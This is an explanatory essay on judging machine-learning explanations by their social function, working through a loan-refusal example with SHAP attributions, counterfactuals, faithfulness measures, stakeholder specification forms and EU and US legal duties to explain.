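# Evaluating machine learning explanations in context: how people read them, what side effects they have and how they perform in real use

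## What machine learning explanations are and what they are for in society

A machine learning model is a program that works out its own rules from past data. Banks use these models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to flag likely diagnoses, and employers use them to sort job applications. Many of the more accurate models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading them, so it is hard to tell why they produced a particular result. The research field that addresses this problem is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. The concern predates the name, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), since the medical system MYCIN already had a component for explaining its advice in the 1970s. In this field, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how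 the model behaves.

### Four explanations of one refusal

In an invented example, a 32-year-old woman applies to a bank for a personal loan. She owes €14,000, earns €31,000 a year, has a three-year credit history and has held her present job for eight years. The bank's model uses these four facts to calculate a risk score, where a higher score means a higher risk of default. Her score is 38, and the bank refuses her application because it refuses all those that score 30 or more. She asks why, and the bank could send her any of the following.

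| Form of explanation | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average score of all applicants: 20. Existing debts: +9. Length of credit history: +6. Income: +4. Time in current job: −1. Your score: 38. |
| Counterfactual explanation | If your existing debts had been €8,500 instead of €14,000, we would have approved your application. |
| Example-based explanation | Here are the five earlier borrowers whose records most resemble yours. Three of them did not repay. |
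| Reason written by a language model | We declined your application mainly because your debts are high compared with those of other applicants. Your short credit history and your income also counted against you. Your eight years in your current job worked in your favour. |

A **feature attribution** gives each of the model's inputs, or features, a number for its contribution to the output. The method needs the model, the applicant's record and a reference to compare the record with. The numbers show how far each input moved the output away from the reference. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most widely used version, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

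SHAP starts from the average output, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. It then adds her inputs one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. In most models the size of a step depends on which inputs are already in, so the calculation covers every possible order (24 orders for four inputs) and takes the average step for each input. The output therefore equals the average output plus the sum of the contributions:

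f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the record x, φ₀ is the average output, and φ₁ to φₙ are the contributions of the n inputs. For the applicant, 38 = 20 + 9 + 6 + 4 − 1.

The contributions are easy to check if the bank's model is a plain weighted sum. Suppose the score is 39.5, plus 1.5 for every €1,000 of debt, minus 0.5 for every €1,000 of income, minus 1 for every year of credit history and minus 0.5 for every year in the job. If the inputs are independent of each other, the SHAP value of an input in such a model is its weight multiplied by the distance between the applicant's value and the average value. The average applicant owes €8,000, so her debts contribute 1.5 × (14 − 8) = 9. The other averages are an income of €39,000, nine years of credit history and six years in the job, and they give the remaining numbers in the same way. (Lundberg and Lee's formula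 for linear models prints the constant, here 39.5, as the starting point. That would bring the total to 57.5, so the starting point has to be the average score.)

The list of contributions depends on the reference. Suppose the bank compares the applicant only with people it approved, who on average owe €7,000, earn €53,000, have ten years of credit history and seven in the job, and score 10. Her score is still 38, but now income contributes 11, debts 10.5, credit history 7 and the job −0.5. Income has moved from third place to first, although the model and her circumstances are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these attribution methods and conclude that none is free of such choices. A large contribution from debts also doesn't show that debt causes people to default. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit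 from why that person is not creditworthy, and an attribution addresses only the first question.

A **counterfactual explanation** names a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Producing one requires the model, the person's record, the outcome they wanted and a measure of how large a change is. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their loan example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Their definition holds all other inputs constant, and the ideal is the smallest change that produces the wanted outcome. The explanation covers only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so nobody has to describe the inside of the model.

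Usually several counterfactuals are true at once. In the weighted sum above, debts of €8,500 would bring the score down to 29.75, and an income of €48,000 would bring it down to 29.5. Wachter and colleagues think that a varied set of counterfactuals will often help more than the single smallest change, because people differ in what they can change.

**Example-based explanations** present one or more cases from the data to show which past cases resemble the current one or shaped how the model treated it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes several kinds, including similar cases, training cases with an unusually strong influence on the model, and prototypes that stand for a whole class. The explanation depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Comparing raw inputs describes the data more than the model, so some methods compare the model's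 internal representations of the cases or give more weight to inputs on which the model relies. The reader may still not see what makes two cases alike. In an example from the paper, two objects are both red and round, and a person may assume that the colour matters when the model relies on the shape.

**Reasons written by a language model.** A language model can turn the result of another method into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a prompt that contains a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP values, the person's record next to figures for accepted applicants, the three largest SHAP values, and instructions on content and style. If the language model carries the content over correctly, the resulting letter answers the same question as the underlying attribution, in words that a lay reader can follow. The researchers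 checked this for five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated the direction of a factor correctly 98.6% of the time, while the two small models did so 71% and 76% of the time. Most of the errors (86%) presented a favourable factor as a reason for the refusal, as would happen if our applicant's letter listed her eight years in one job as a reason for refusing her.

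Strict instructions do not reliably prevent this. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model only the strongest factors and their signs. In one case they audited, the model reversed three of the four signs. An accurate letter can also mislead. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails on two grounds: they have too many assets, and they own a suitable home. The language model correctly cites the assets. The family could bring their assets under the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home.

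Sometimes the language model explains a decision it made itself. Researchers disagree about how faithful such explanations are, meaning how well they agree with what the model actually does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help other models predict what the first one will do, correcting roughly a third of the wrong predictions in the best cases. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them. Both could be right, since an explanation can help predict what a model will do without describing how it reached its decision.

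### One output or the whole model

All the explanations in the table are local, meaning that each concerns one output. A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves, for instance with a chart of how the score rises with debt across all applicants. You cannot get a global explanation just by combining local ones. Even if the applicant's letter is accurate, it cannot show whether the bank's model refuses people in their thirties more often than people in their fifties with the same finances.

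Explanations also differ in where they come from. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, call a model directly interpretable if most of the people who need to understand it can do so from its own structure, as with a small decision tree. The weighted sum above is directly interpretable because anyone can read its five numbers. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model "is the model itself". Lenders may prefer a more complicated model for its accuracy. Pratama and Tseng's credit model combines four different tree-based learners and a neural network, and no one could read a reason for refusal off its parameters. Such a model needs a post-hoc explanation, which an additional method produces after training. Because this method is separate from the model, its explanation may not match how the model works. A directly interpretable model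 avoids this problem, though readers may still misunderstand it.

### What the explanation is supposed to make possible

People rarely want an explanation of a loan refusal for its own sake. The social function of an explanation is what it is supposed to let people do, such as contest, correct, decide, learn or hold someone to account. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) use this term in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) use a closely related term, "functional role", in *“Explanation” is Not a Technical Term*, and define it by asking how someone is going to use the explanation. They complain that a system's output can meet a technical definition of explanation and be of no use for the purpose it was needed for.

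An explanation of a single loan refusal can serve several purposes. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the bank is using the model's output to decide about. If she wants to contest the refusal, the attribution helps if it leads her to a mistake in her file. For example, the bank may have recorded €14,000 of debt after she had paid off half. If she wants to qualify next year, the counterfactual is more useful to her than the +6 for a short credit history, because she can do nothing about that except wait.

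The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar past applicants. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) argues that a comparison with another person offers the applicant little or nothing, though it might help an engineer. The engineer wants to correct the model, so the +6 may be the most interesting number on the list, because it raises the question of whether credit history should be an input at all. Hancox-Li and Kumar likewise observe that an explanation highlighting something the decision subject cannot change may help a data scientist who is choosing inputs.

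A regulator who wants to hold the bank to account needs to know how the system treats applicants in general. A good explanation of one refusal is weak evidence of that, even where the law entitles the applicant to an explanation, as the EU's AI Act does.

These people are all stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by the model, and their interests can conflict. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, note that a lender may fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well. The bank can act on that fear because it is also the provider, the organisation that produces the explanation and chooses its form. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys research on how people explain things to each other. He finds that explanations also serve to persuade and to assign blame, and that the explainer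 and the recipient may want different things. A bank that wants its customer to accept the refusal has a reason to choose the most convincing letter, which may not be the one that helps her contest it.

### The four contextual factors

Hancox-Li, then at the bank Capital One, and Kumar, at the University of Utah, presented their paper at FAccT 2021, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They drew on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy concerned with how people's social position affects what they know, to criticise research on feature attribution. Papers in that area, they found, tend to propose a method, show that it has certain desirable properties and apply it to some datasets to see whether the results make sense. They recommended asking how well an explanation performs its social function, and named four factors that bear on this:

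- how stakeholders interpret the explanation;
- what unintended consequences it has;
- how it performs in realistic applications, as opposed to toy datasets or problems;
- which contexts could cause the explanation method to fail.

They offered these as examples, so the list is open, and they thought that much of their advice applied beyond feature attribution.

An evaluator using the factors starts by writing down who needs the explanation and what it must achieve, because this is the standard for judging every later result. Tests that specify no user or purpose can still catch an explanation that disagrees with its model, but they cannot show whether it achieves its purpose. The evaluator next calculates whether any explanation could improve the decision in question, since this takes little effort and may show that none could. The evaluator then tests how people read the explanation and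 looks for conditions under which that reading is false. The next step is to examine the consequences for people who decide with the model's help, people who act on what they were told, and anyone trying to detect unfair treatment. Much of this evidence will come from small datasets and simplified tasks, so the evaluator has to ask how far it applies to real use before reaching a verdict.

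## Why judge an explanation in its context, and what context-free tests still show

A context-free test is a test of an explanation method that specifies no user, purpose or setting. Hancox-Li and Kumar think that researchers rely on such tests too much. One can set out their argument in four premises:

1. People value an explanation of a model mainly for what it lets them do.
2. They want to do different things, so an explanation that helps one person may fail another.
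3. Whoever designs an explanation method has to decide what "importance" means, and each decision suits some uses better than others.
4. A test that specifies no use cannot measure how well an explanation suits one.

It follows that nobody can call a property of a method desirable without saying who wants it and for what.

### The case for context

Usefulness matters more for explanations of models than for hypotheses in the natural sciences, which researchers also judge by how well they fit existing theory. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite two user studies of SHAP to show how much a method's usefulness can depend on its purpose. In one, SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data. In the other, its explanations fitted human intuition well. A single quality score for SHAP would hide this difference.

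Statisticians traditionally looked for important inputs so that they could drop the rest and describe a real phenomenon with a simpler model. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed that an input is important if deleting it seriously reduces prediction accuracy. His definition suits people who care about prediction, and it influenced many later methods.

The argument draws on the idea of situated knowledge, which Hancox-Li and Kumar take from the feminist theorists Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding. People always investigate from some position, and their experience and interests affect what they ask and what they notice. Haraway calls the pretence of seeing from nowhere the "god trick". At our bank, the applicant may recognise a mistake in her file that a data scientist could not notice. Some feminist theorists go further and hold that people with the least power often have the more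 accurate view. The four premises do not depend on that claim, so a reader can reject it and still accept the argument.

Hancox-Li and Kumar use these ideas to criticise the usual template for a paper on feature attribution, described in the previous section. The designers in such a paper often present the desirable properties as axioms that the method must satisfy, and justify them as intuitive. Hancox-Li and Kumar ask, "Desirable to whom? For what purposes?" The final step, checking that the results on a dataset make sense, is also weak, because an explanation may look odd when the method is faulty or when the model itself is odd, and a sensible-looking one may merely match what the researchers expected. Some papers add a user study, but the participants often learn little about what the predictions are for.

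The premises show that context-free tests are not enough, but not that they are useless. Hancox-Li and Kumar therefore need a further claim to support their advice to use benchmarks with extreme caution or avoid them. They argue that a fixed benchmark pushes researchers in a few directions and favours some audiences over others. That is plausible, but it is a stronger reason to avoid treating a benchmark as the goal than to avoid running one.

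### Three models with the same attribution

Only the Shapley value satisfies all three of the following axioms for dividing a gain among players. Players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in a combination of two games is the sum of their shares in each. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that other rules become possible if one drops any of the three. They add that game theorists have described the last axiom, additivity, as "mathematically convenient".

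SHAP values must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. This requirement suits a weighted sum, where each input has its own separate effect, but it causes trouble when inputs work together. For example, the model f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 at a baseline where both are 0. If the inputs are changed from 0 to 1 one at a time, the output rises only with the second change, so the second input gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 0.5. Yet setting either input back to 0 lowers the output by 1. These two effects add up to 2, so two SHAP values that must add up to 1 cannot equal both.

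Two other models give the same attribution:

| Model | SHAP values when both inputs are 1 | Change in output if one input returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ (both inputs are necessary) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ (each input acts separately) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The larger of x₁ and x₂ (either input is enough) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the output is a penalty on a loan application and the inputs are two adverse entries in the applicant's file. If one entry is a mistake, correcting it could remove all, half or none of the penalty, depending on the model, and the attribution doesn't show which. Attributions can also fail to reflect the size of the inputs. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, so inputs of 10 and 0.1, whose product is 1, would get 0.5 each.

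A US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons with a form of the Shapley value. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which this method fails the applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise her risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had misrecorded her credit use, the notice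 would give her no reason to check it.

The Wells Fargo method still divides responsibility for the score without counting a joint effect twice, as its designers intended. Ranking the reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always be better. If either of two entries is enough for a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so that ranking would include neither.

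### Two answers about a postcode

The attribution for our loan applicant assumed the inputs were independent. When they are not, an evaluator needs to know which version of SHAP the provider used. The versions differ in how they fill in the inputs still missing at each step. **Interventional** SHAP draws them from the population regardless of the inputs already known. **Observational** SHAP, also called conditional SHAP, uses only values that occur together with the known ones.

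Suppose a bank's model calculates each applicant's score from income alone. The bank also holds each applicant's postcode, which in this town matches income perfectly. The average score is 20 and one applicant scores 30, so an explanation of that score has to divide the 10-point difference among the features.

- In the interventional version, adding the postcode never moves the expected score, because the incomes filled in do not depend on it. Income gets 10 and postcode gets 0.
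- In the observational version, the postcode reveals the income. Whichever of the two goes in first moves the expected score by 10, and the other adds nothing. Each gets 5.

An engineer who wants to remove unused inputs needs the interventional answer, which shows that the postcode has no effect on the output and can be deleted. An engineer or scientist studying patterns in the world may need the observational one. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes than the interventional one, because it spread credit to relevant genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones.

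The applicant who wants a better score is also better off with the interventional answer, since moving house would not help her. Chen and colleagues tested this with data from LendingClub, an online lending platform. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, though, because in their model the interventional value measures the effect of setting an input to its average.

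Hancox-Li and Kumar object that applicants can rarely change one thing at a time. In the weighted sum from the previous section, a new job that pays €8,000 more would take 4 points off our applicant's score. But it would also reset her eight years in her current job, which would add 4 points back and leave her score at 38.

A discrimination auditor wants to know whether scores follow postcodes, because lenders have used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. The interventional value of zero is correct but doesn't help this auditor, who needs the warning that the observational value of 5 provides. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a mortality model that did not use body mass index. The observational version still gave the index credit because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use.

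But the auditor should not read the 5 as a measurement, because it depends on which inputs the bank lists. If the bank leaves out postcode, income gets all 10 points. If it adds a third input that matches the other two perfectly, each gets 3.3. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

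Kumar and colleagues see problems with both versions. The observational version requires much extra modelling of how the inputs relate, and the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a high income in the poorest postcode. Chen and colleagues, who include SHAP's inventors, reply that each version is right for some applications. The two groups disagree about how serious the problems are, but agree that neither version is best for every purpose.

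### Faithfulness as a minimum

An explanation can be useful and false. A letter that blames the wrong factor might still lead a loan applicant to pay off debts and get approved next time. Critics of contextual evaluation can fairly say that this is dangerous and that faithfulness has to come first. Shanklin and colleagues give examples of the harm: a doctor may accept a diagnosis on the wrong grounds, a developer may repair the wrong part of a model, and a lender may hide a protected characteristic behind an innocent reason. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue that a useful explanation must meet minimum thresholds for both faithfulness and intelligibility. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so clear writing cannot make up for a false reason.

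This objection is valid, but context still matters because an evaluator must decide what an explanation means before testing whether it is accurate. For example, an evaluator could apply three common measures of faithfulness to an explanation that names x₁ as the only reason for an output of 1.

**Comprehensiveness** is how much the output drops when the evaluator removes the inputs that the explanation names. A larger drop is better. In the model x₁ × x₂, removing x₁ takes the output from 1 to 0, which is the best possible result.

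**Sufficiency** is the drop in the model's output when the evaluator keeps only the named inputs. A small drop is good. Keeping only x₁ also takes the output to 0, the worst possible result. In the model that takes the larger of the two inputs, both results are reversed. "x₁ is the reason" can mean that the output depends on x₁ or that x₁ is enough to produce it, and each measure tests one of these meanings.

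**Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. Take x₁ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, where removing an input sets it to 0. If the evaluator removes one input at a time, the attribution (1, 1) is exact and (0.5, 0.5) is wrong by 0.5 each time. If the evaluator removes both together, (0.5, 0.5) is exact and (1, 1) is wrong by 1.

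Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, and that the explanation's purpose must supply the rest. For example, a refusal notice should show applicants where they fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. Wells Fargo's published illustration uses a much stronger profile, although its method allows other choices. The previous section showed that changing the reference can move income from third place to first.

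Faithfulness to the model may also not be enough. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Removing age makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that highlights age scores well on the usual faithfulness tests. The explanation is a fair description of the model, but a doctor who concludes from it that age is a risk factor for the disease is mistaken.

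Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what each group of people needs to know, define correctness formally for each use, and then test methods on artificial data where they know the answer. They argue that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a doctor and a developer. Their preference for formal tests is compatible with the position of Hancox-Li and Kumar, who do not want to abandon formal methods but ask researchers to state what a formal framework leaves out.

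### Comparing results across methods and settings

Context-free tests have practical advantages. A computer can score thousands of explanations without human participants, whereas Sarpong and Commey describe studies of real use as expensive and low in statistical power. Different laboratories can also run the same test. Hancox-Li and Kumar concede that removing context makes comparison easier, but argue that it also removes social factors that may determine whether an explanation is useful.

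The scores are less comparable than they look. Two popular tests delete or insert inputs in the order of importance an explanation gives them and track the model's output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the resulting ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces a missing input. *XAI-Units* (2025) adds that most scores give only a rough idea of how methods compare, because nobody knows the correct attribution for a typical model. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes to judge a metric by how often it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher, but this requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known. Scores can therefore be compared when the tests use the same model, output and reference and check the same claim. A cheap test is then a good way to discard weak methods before paying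 for a user study.

Contextual evidence has its own weakness, since a result from one setting may not hold in another. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, offer some evidence on how widely such results might apply. They asked 35 experts and 32 potential users to rate the importance of twelve criteria for explanations used for different purposes. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as lending, hiring or medical diagnosis. The experts' priorities changed significantly with the purpose but not with the application. Across both groups, the importance of covering everything the model uses was rated 4.28 out of 5 for auditing a model and 3.34 for supporting a decision. Faithfulness was rated most important overall, though not for every purpose.

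This suggests that evidence may carry over better from a bank's auditors to a hospital's auditors than from the bank's auditors to its loan officers. The study is weak support for such a rule, because it had only about seven experts per application and recorded opinions about what would matter. The objection still holds, so anyone applying a result elsewhere has to argue that the two settings are alike. Using a context-free score also requires an argument that the score is relevant to the particular setting.

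### Whether users decide what is good

If context decides what makes an explanation good, a bank might argue that its refusal letter is good because customers like it. Hancox-Li and Kumar deny that their position is relativist in this way. Following Harding, they hold that one view can be "less false" than another even if nobody can claim the whole truth. But they give no rule for telling which of two explanations is less false, so their denial alone does not answer the bank's argument.

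Anyone with access to the model can run it to check whether debts of €8,500 would have led to approval, so the answer doesn't depend on what the reader thinks. An explanation's popularity is also different from its social function. If the letter is supposed to let applicants contest mistakes, the evaluator should count how many mistakes they find, and a letter that everyone likes may do badly. Opinions are poor evidence of correctness. Haufe and colleagues note that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model relies on a pattern not yet known, and that people can feel they understand a wrong explanation.

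Judging explanations in context is therefore not relativism, as long as the evaluator requires a minimum of faithfulness and measures how well the explanation serves a function. The bank's purposes still conflict with the applicant's, and considering context does not settle whose aim counts. Hancox-Li and Kumar propose involving people with little power in designing explanations and running studies with groups that algorithms have put at a disadvantage. That is an ethical position, and an evaluator who adopts or rejects it should say so.

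### Tests to pass before a user study

If an explanation misdescribes the model, a user study may only measure how convincing the mistake is. Four tests that need no participants should therefore come first, on a pass-or-fail basis:

| Test | What the evaluator does | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Repeats the calculation from the provider's description of the model, output, inputs, reference and method | The numbers have no definite meaning |
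| Known answers | Applies the method to small models whose behaviour one can work out by hand | The method or its software is faulty |
| Randomisation | Replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, or retrains it on shuffled outcomes, and looks for a change in the explanation | The explanation does not depend on what the model learned |
| Claim check | Writes down what the explanation claims and runs the model on cases that could refute it | The explanation is false for this model |

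For the first test, Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item reporting checklist, which includes the version of SHAP and the random seeds. The test of known answers can use the three small models above. It is better at exposing faults than at proving a method sound, because artificial cases cannot cover every real one. Sarpong and Commey also report that guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods for highlighting parts of an image, failed when researchers randomised the model. A method that passes may still not be useful to anyone.

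The claim check depends partly on context, because the claim depends on the use, but it is often simple to carry out. For a counterfactual, the evaluator enters the changed record and sees whether the decision changes. The counterfactual about our applicant's debts passes. For a letter written by a language model, the evaluator checks that each factor counted in the direction stated. For an attribution, the evaluator changes inputs singly and together and compares the results with what the intended reader would take the numbers to mean. Later tests check whether the explanation remains stable for similar applicants.

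An explanation method should not have to rank high on a benchmark or produce sensible-looking explanations to be considered. A proof that it satisfies an axiom counts only if the evaluator can say why the axiom matters for the intended use. For example, a bank that has to divide responsibility for a score has a reason to want contributions that add up to that score, but an applicant looking for a mistake in her file does not.

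## Writing down who needs the explanation and what it must achieve

People need explanations for different things, so an evaluator has to decide whose need to test and should write this down before testing. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily try many measures and report whichever came out well. If an explanation has no effect and someone checks 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

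### A form with six fields

This is a completed specification for two people in the loan example, with invented numbers:

| Field | Applicant | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | People whose loan application the bank has refused | Officers who can overrule the model |
| What they already know | Their own finances, but not what the bank has recorded or how the model works | Lending rules and typical borrowers, but not how the model calculates the score |
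| What they must be able to do | Find a wrong entry in the record and ask the bank to correct it | Overrule wrong recommendations and follow right ones |
| Stakes | Losing a loan for which they qualify | Wrong refusals for applicants, unpaid loans for the bank |
| Time available | Ten minutes at home | Three minutes per application |
| Observable success | At least 80% of readers find a mistake planted in the record, and at most 25% report one when there is none | Officers decide at least 3 more cases in 100 correctly than with the score alone |

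Each column covers one kind of recipient and one purpose. An applicant who also wants to qualify next year needs a further column.

The third field should name an action. "Understand the decision" is too vague because two evaluators could disagree about whether it had happened. The success field needs a result that an outsider can observe, and usually a comparison. For the applicant, the obvious comparison is a plain copy of her record. If readers find just as many mistakes with the copy alone, the explanation adds nothing for this purpose.

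The pass mark depends partly on the stakes. A needless query takes the bank a few minutes, whereas a missed mistake can lose the applicant her loan, so the form allows more false alarms (25%) than missed mistakes (20%). The time available rules out some explanations, such as a ten-page report for an officer with three minutes. The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, in their 2020 guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, similarly tell organisations to consider the impact on the person and the urgency of the decision. Their other three contextual factors are the domain, the data and the audience.

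### What recipients know and what they need to do

Job titles are a poor guide to who needs an explanation and what it must achieve. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out that doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, yet need different explanations because they know different things. An auditor may want to see individual inputs in as much detail as a developer does, but lack the developer's training. People's needs also change as they get used to a system.

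Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people by what they know and distinguish three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long education, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting, which makes nine combinations. Our applicant may have no formal knowledge of machine learning or lending, which would put her at the bottom of a scale from novice to expert, but she knows that she paid off half her debts. She needs this personal knowledge to find the mistake, so the explanation has to show her the figure the bank used.

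The framework describes needs separately, on three levels. At the top are understanding and trust, which the researchers treat as long-term goals that nobody achieves directly. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving a model;
- complying with rules;
- deciding how to act on an output;
- justifying an action;
- learning how one's data is used;
- learning about a subject;
- contesting a decision.

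The bottom level consists of tasks such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives. The loan officer judges reliability to decide whether to follow the score, while the applicant's lawyer judges it to argue against the score.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from people's roles instead. They distinguish users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who put a system to use) and regulators. From more than 100 publications they collected 29 things that these groups want, including fairness, usability and legal compliance. The list is useful for noticing that a specification has left someone out, but it is weak evidence that explanations deliver any of these things, because most of the publications only claimed that they do. Where a publication did not say who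 wanted something, the researchers mostly relied on common sense to decide who did.

Their model of how explanations work is more useful for the success field. In this model, an explanation method supplies information, which improves someone's understanding, which helps that person get what they want. The context affects the last two steps. An evaluator who measures both understanding and the final result can see which step fails. If applicants can point to the mistake but never ask for a correction, the obstacle may be the complaints procedure, in which case rewriting the letter will not help.

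Martens and colleagues give five purposes: getting people to accept a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving models, and long-term learning. Revealing faulty reasoning comes close to contesting a decision, but of the three groups, only Suresh and colleagues list contesting as a separate need. Langer and colleagues' 29 items include neither contesting nor recourse, which is a person's ability to change an unfavourable decision about them by changing something about their situation. An evaluator who filled in the form using only that list could easily miss what the refused applicant wants most.

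### Which qualities matter for which purpose

Once the form names a purpose, the survey by Liao and colleagues offers some guidance on which qualities to look for. The potential users in it were crowd workers with experience of investing, who first had to pass at least half of twelve short exercises that taught them what the criteria meant. The experts gave these average ratings out of 5:

| Purpose | Highest-rated criteria | Lowest-rated criterion |
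|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, uncertainty 4.24 | Personalisation 2.67 |
| Assessing what a model can do | Translucence 4.40, uncertainty 4.29, comprehensibility 4.20 | Novelty 2.51 |
| Supporting a decision | Interactivity 4.29, uncertainty 4.26, faithfulness 4.14 | Completeness 3.11 |
| Adjusting how a system behaves | Uncertainty 4.31, interactivity 4.31, translucence 4.29 | Novelty 2.91 |
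| Learning about a subject | Translucence 4.23, faithfulness 4.20, stability 4.17 | Coherence 3.03 |
| Auditing a model | Faithfulness 4.54, translucence 4.43, completeness 4.37 | Novelty 2.37 |

"Uncertainty" here means showing how sure the model is, and "translucence" means being open about the explanation's limits. An explanation is stable if it stays consistent across similar cases, complete if it covers everything the model uses, and coherent if it fits what the reader already knows.

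The low rating for completeness is a reason to give our loan officer an explanation that shows how sure the model is, rather than one that lists every input. With only 35 experts, a difference as small as 4.29 versus 4.26 is not meaningful.

The survey is less useful for the applicant, because Liao and colleagues left out contesting as a purpose to concentrate on immediate use. Auditing is the closest purpose it covers, since auditors also look for faults. But auditors have more time and training than most applicants, so an evaluator who uses auditors' priorities would have to show that they suit the applicant.

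### What the law requires

A legal duty to explain can settle part of the form, because each duty has a function of its own:

| Duty | Function | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Lets people contest an automated decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Helps people exercise their rights after a decision that relied on a high-risk system | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but its reach is uncertain |
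| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Lets organisations interpret a system's output and use it properly | Applies to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 |
| US adverse-action notice | Lets applicants correct mistakes and learn where they fell short | In force |

**The GDPR.** When a system makes a decision with significant effects without human involvement, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

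The CJEU held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data the system used. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

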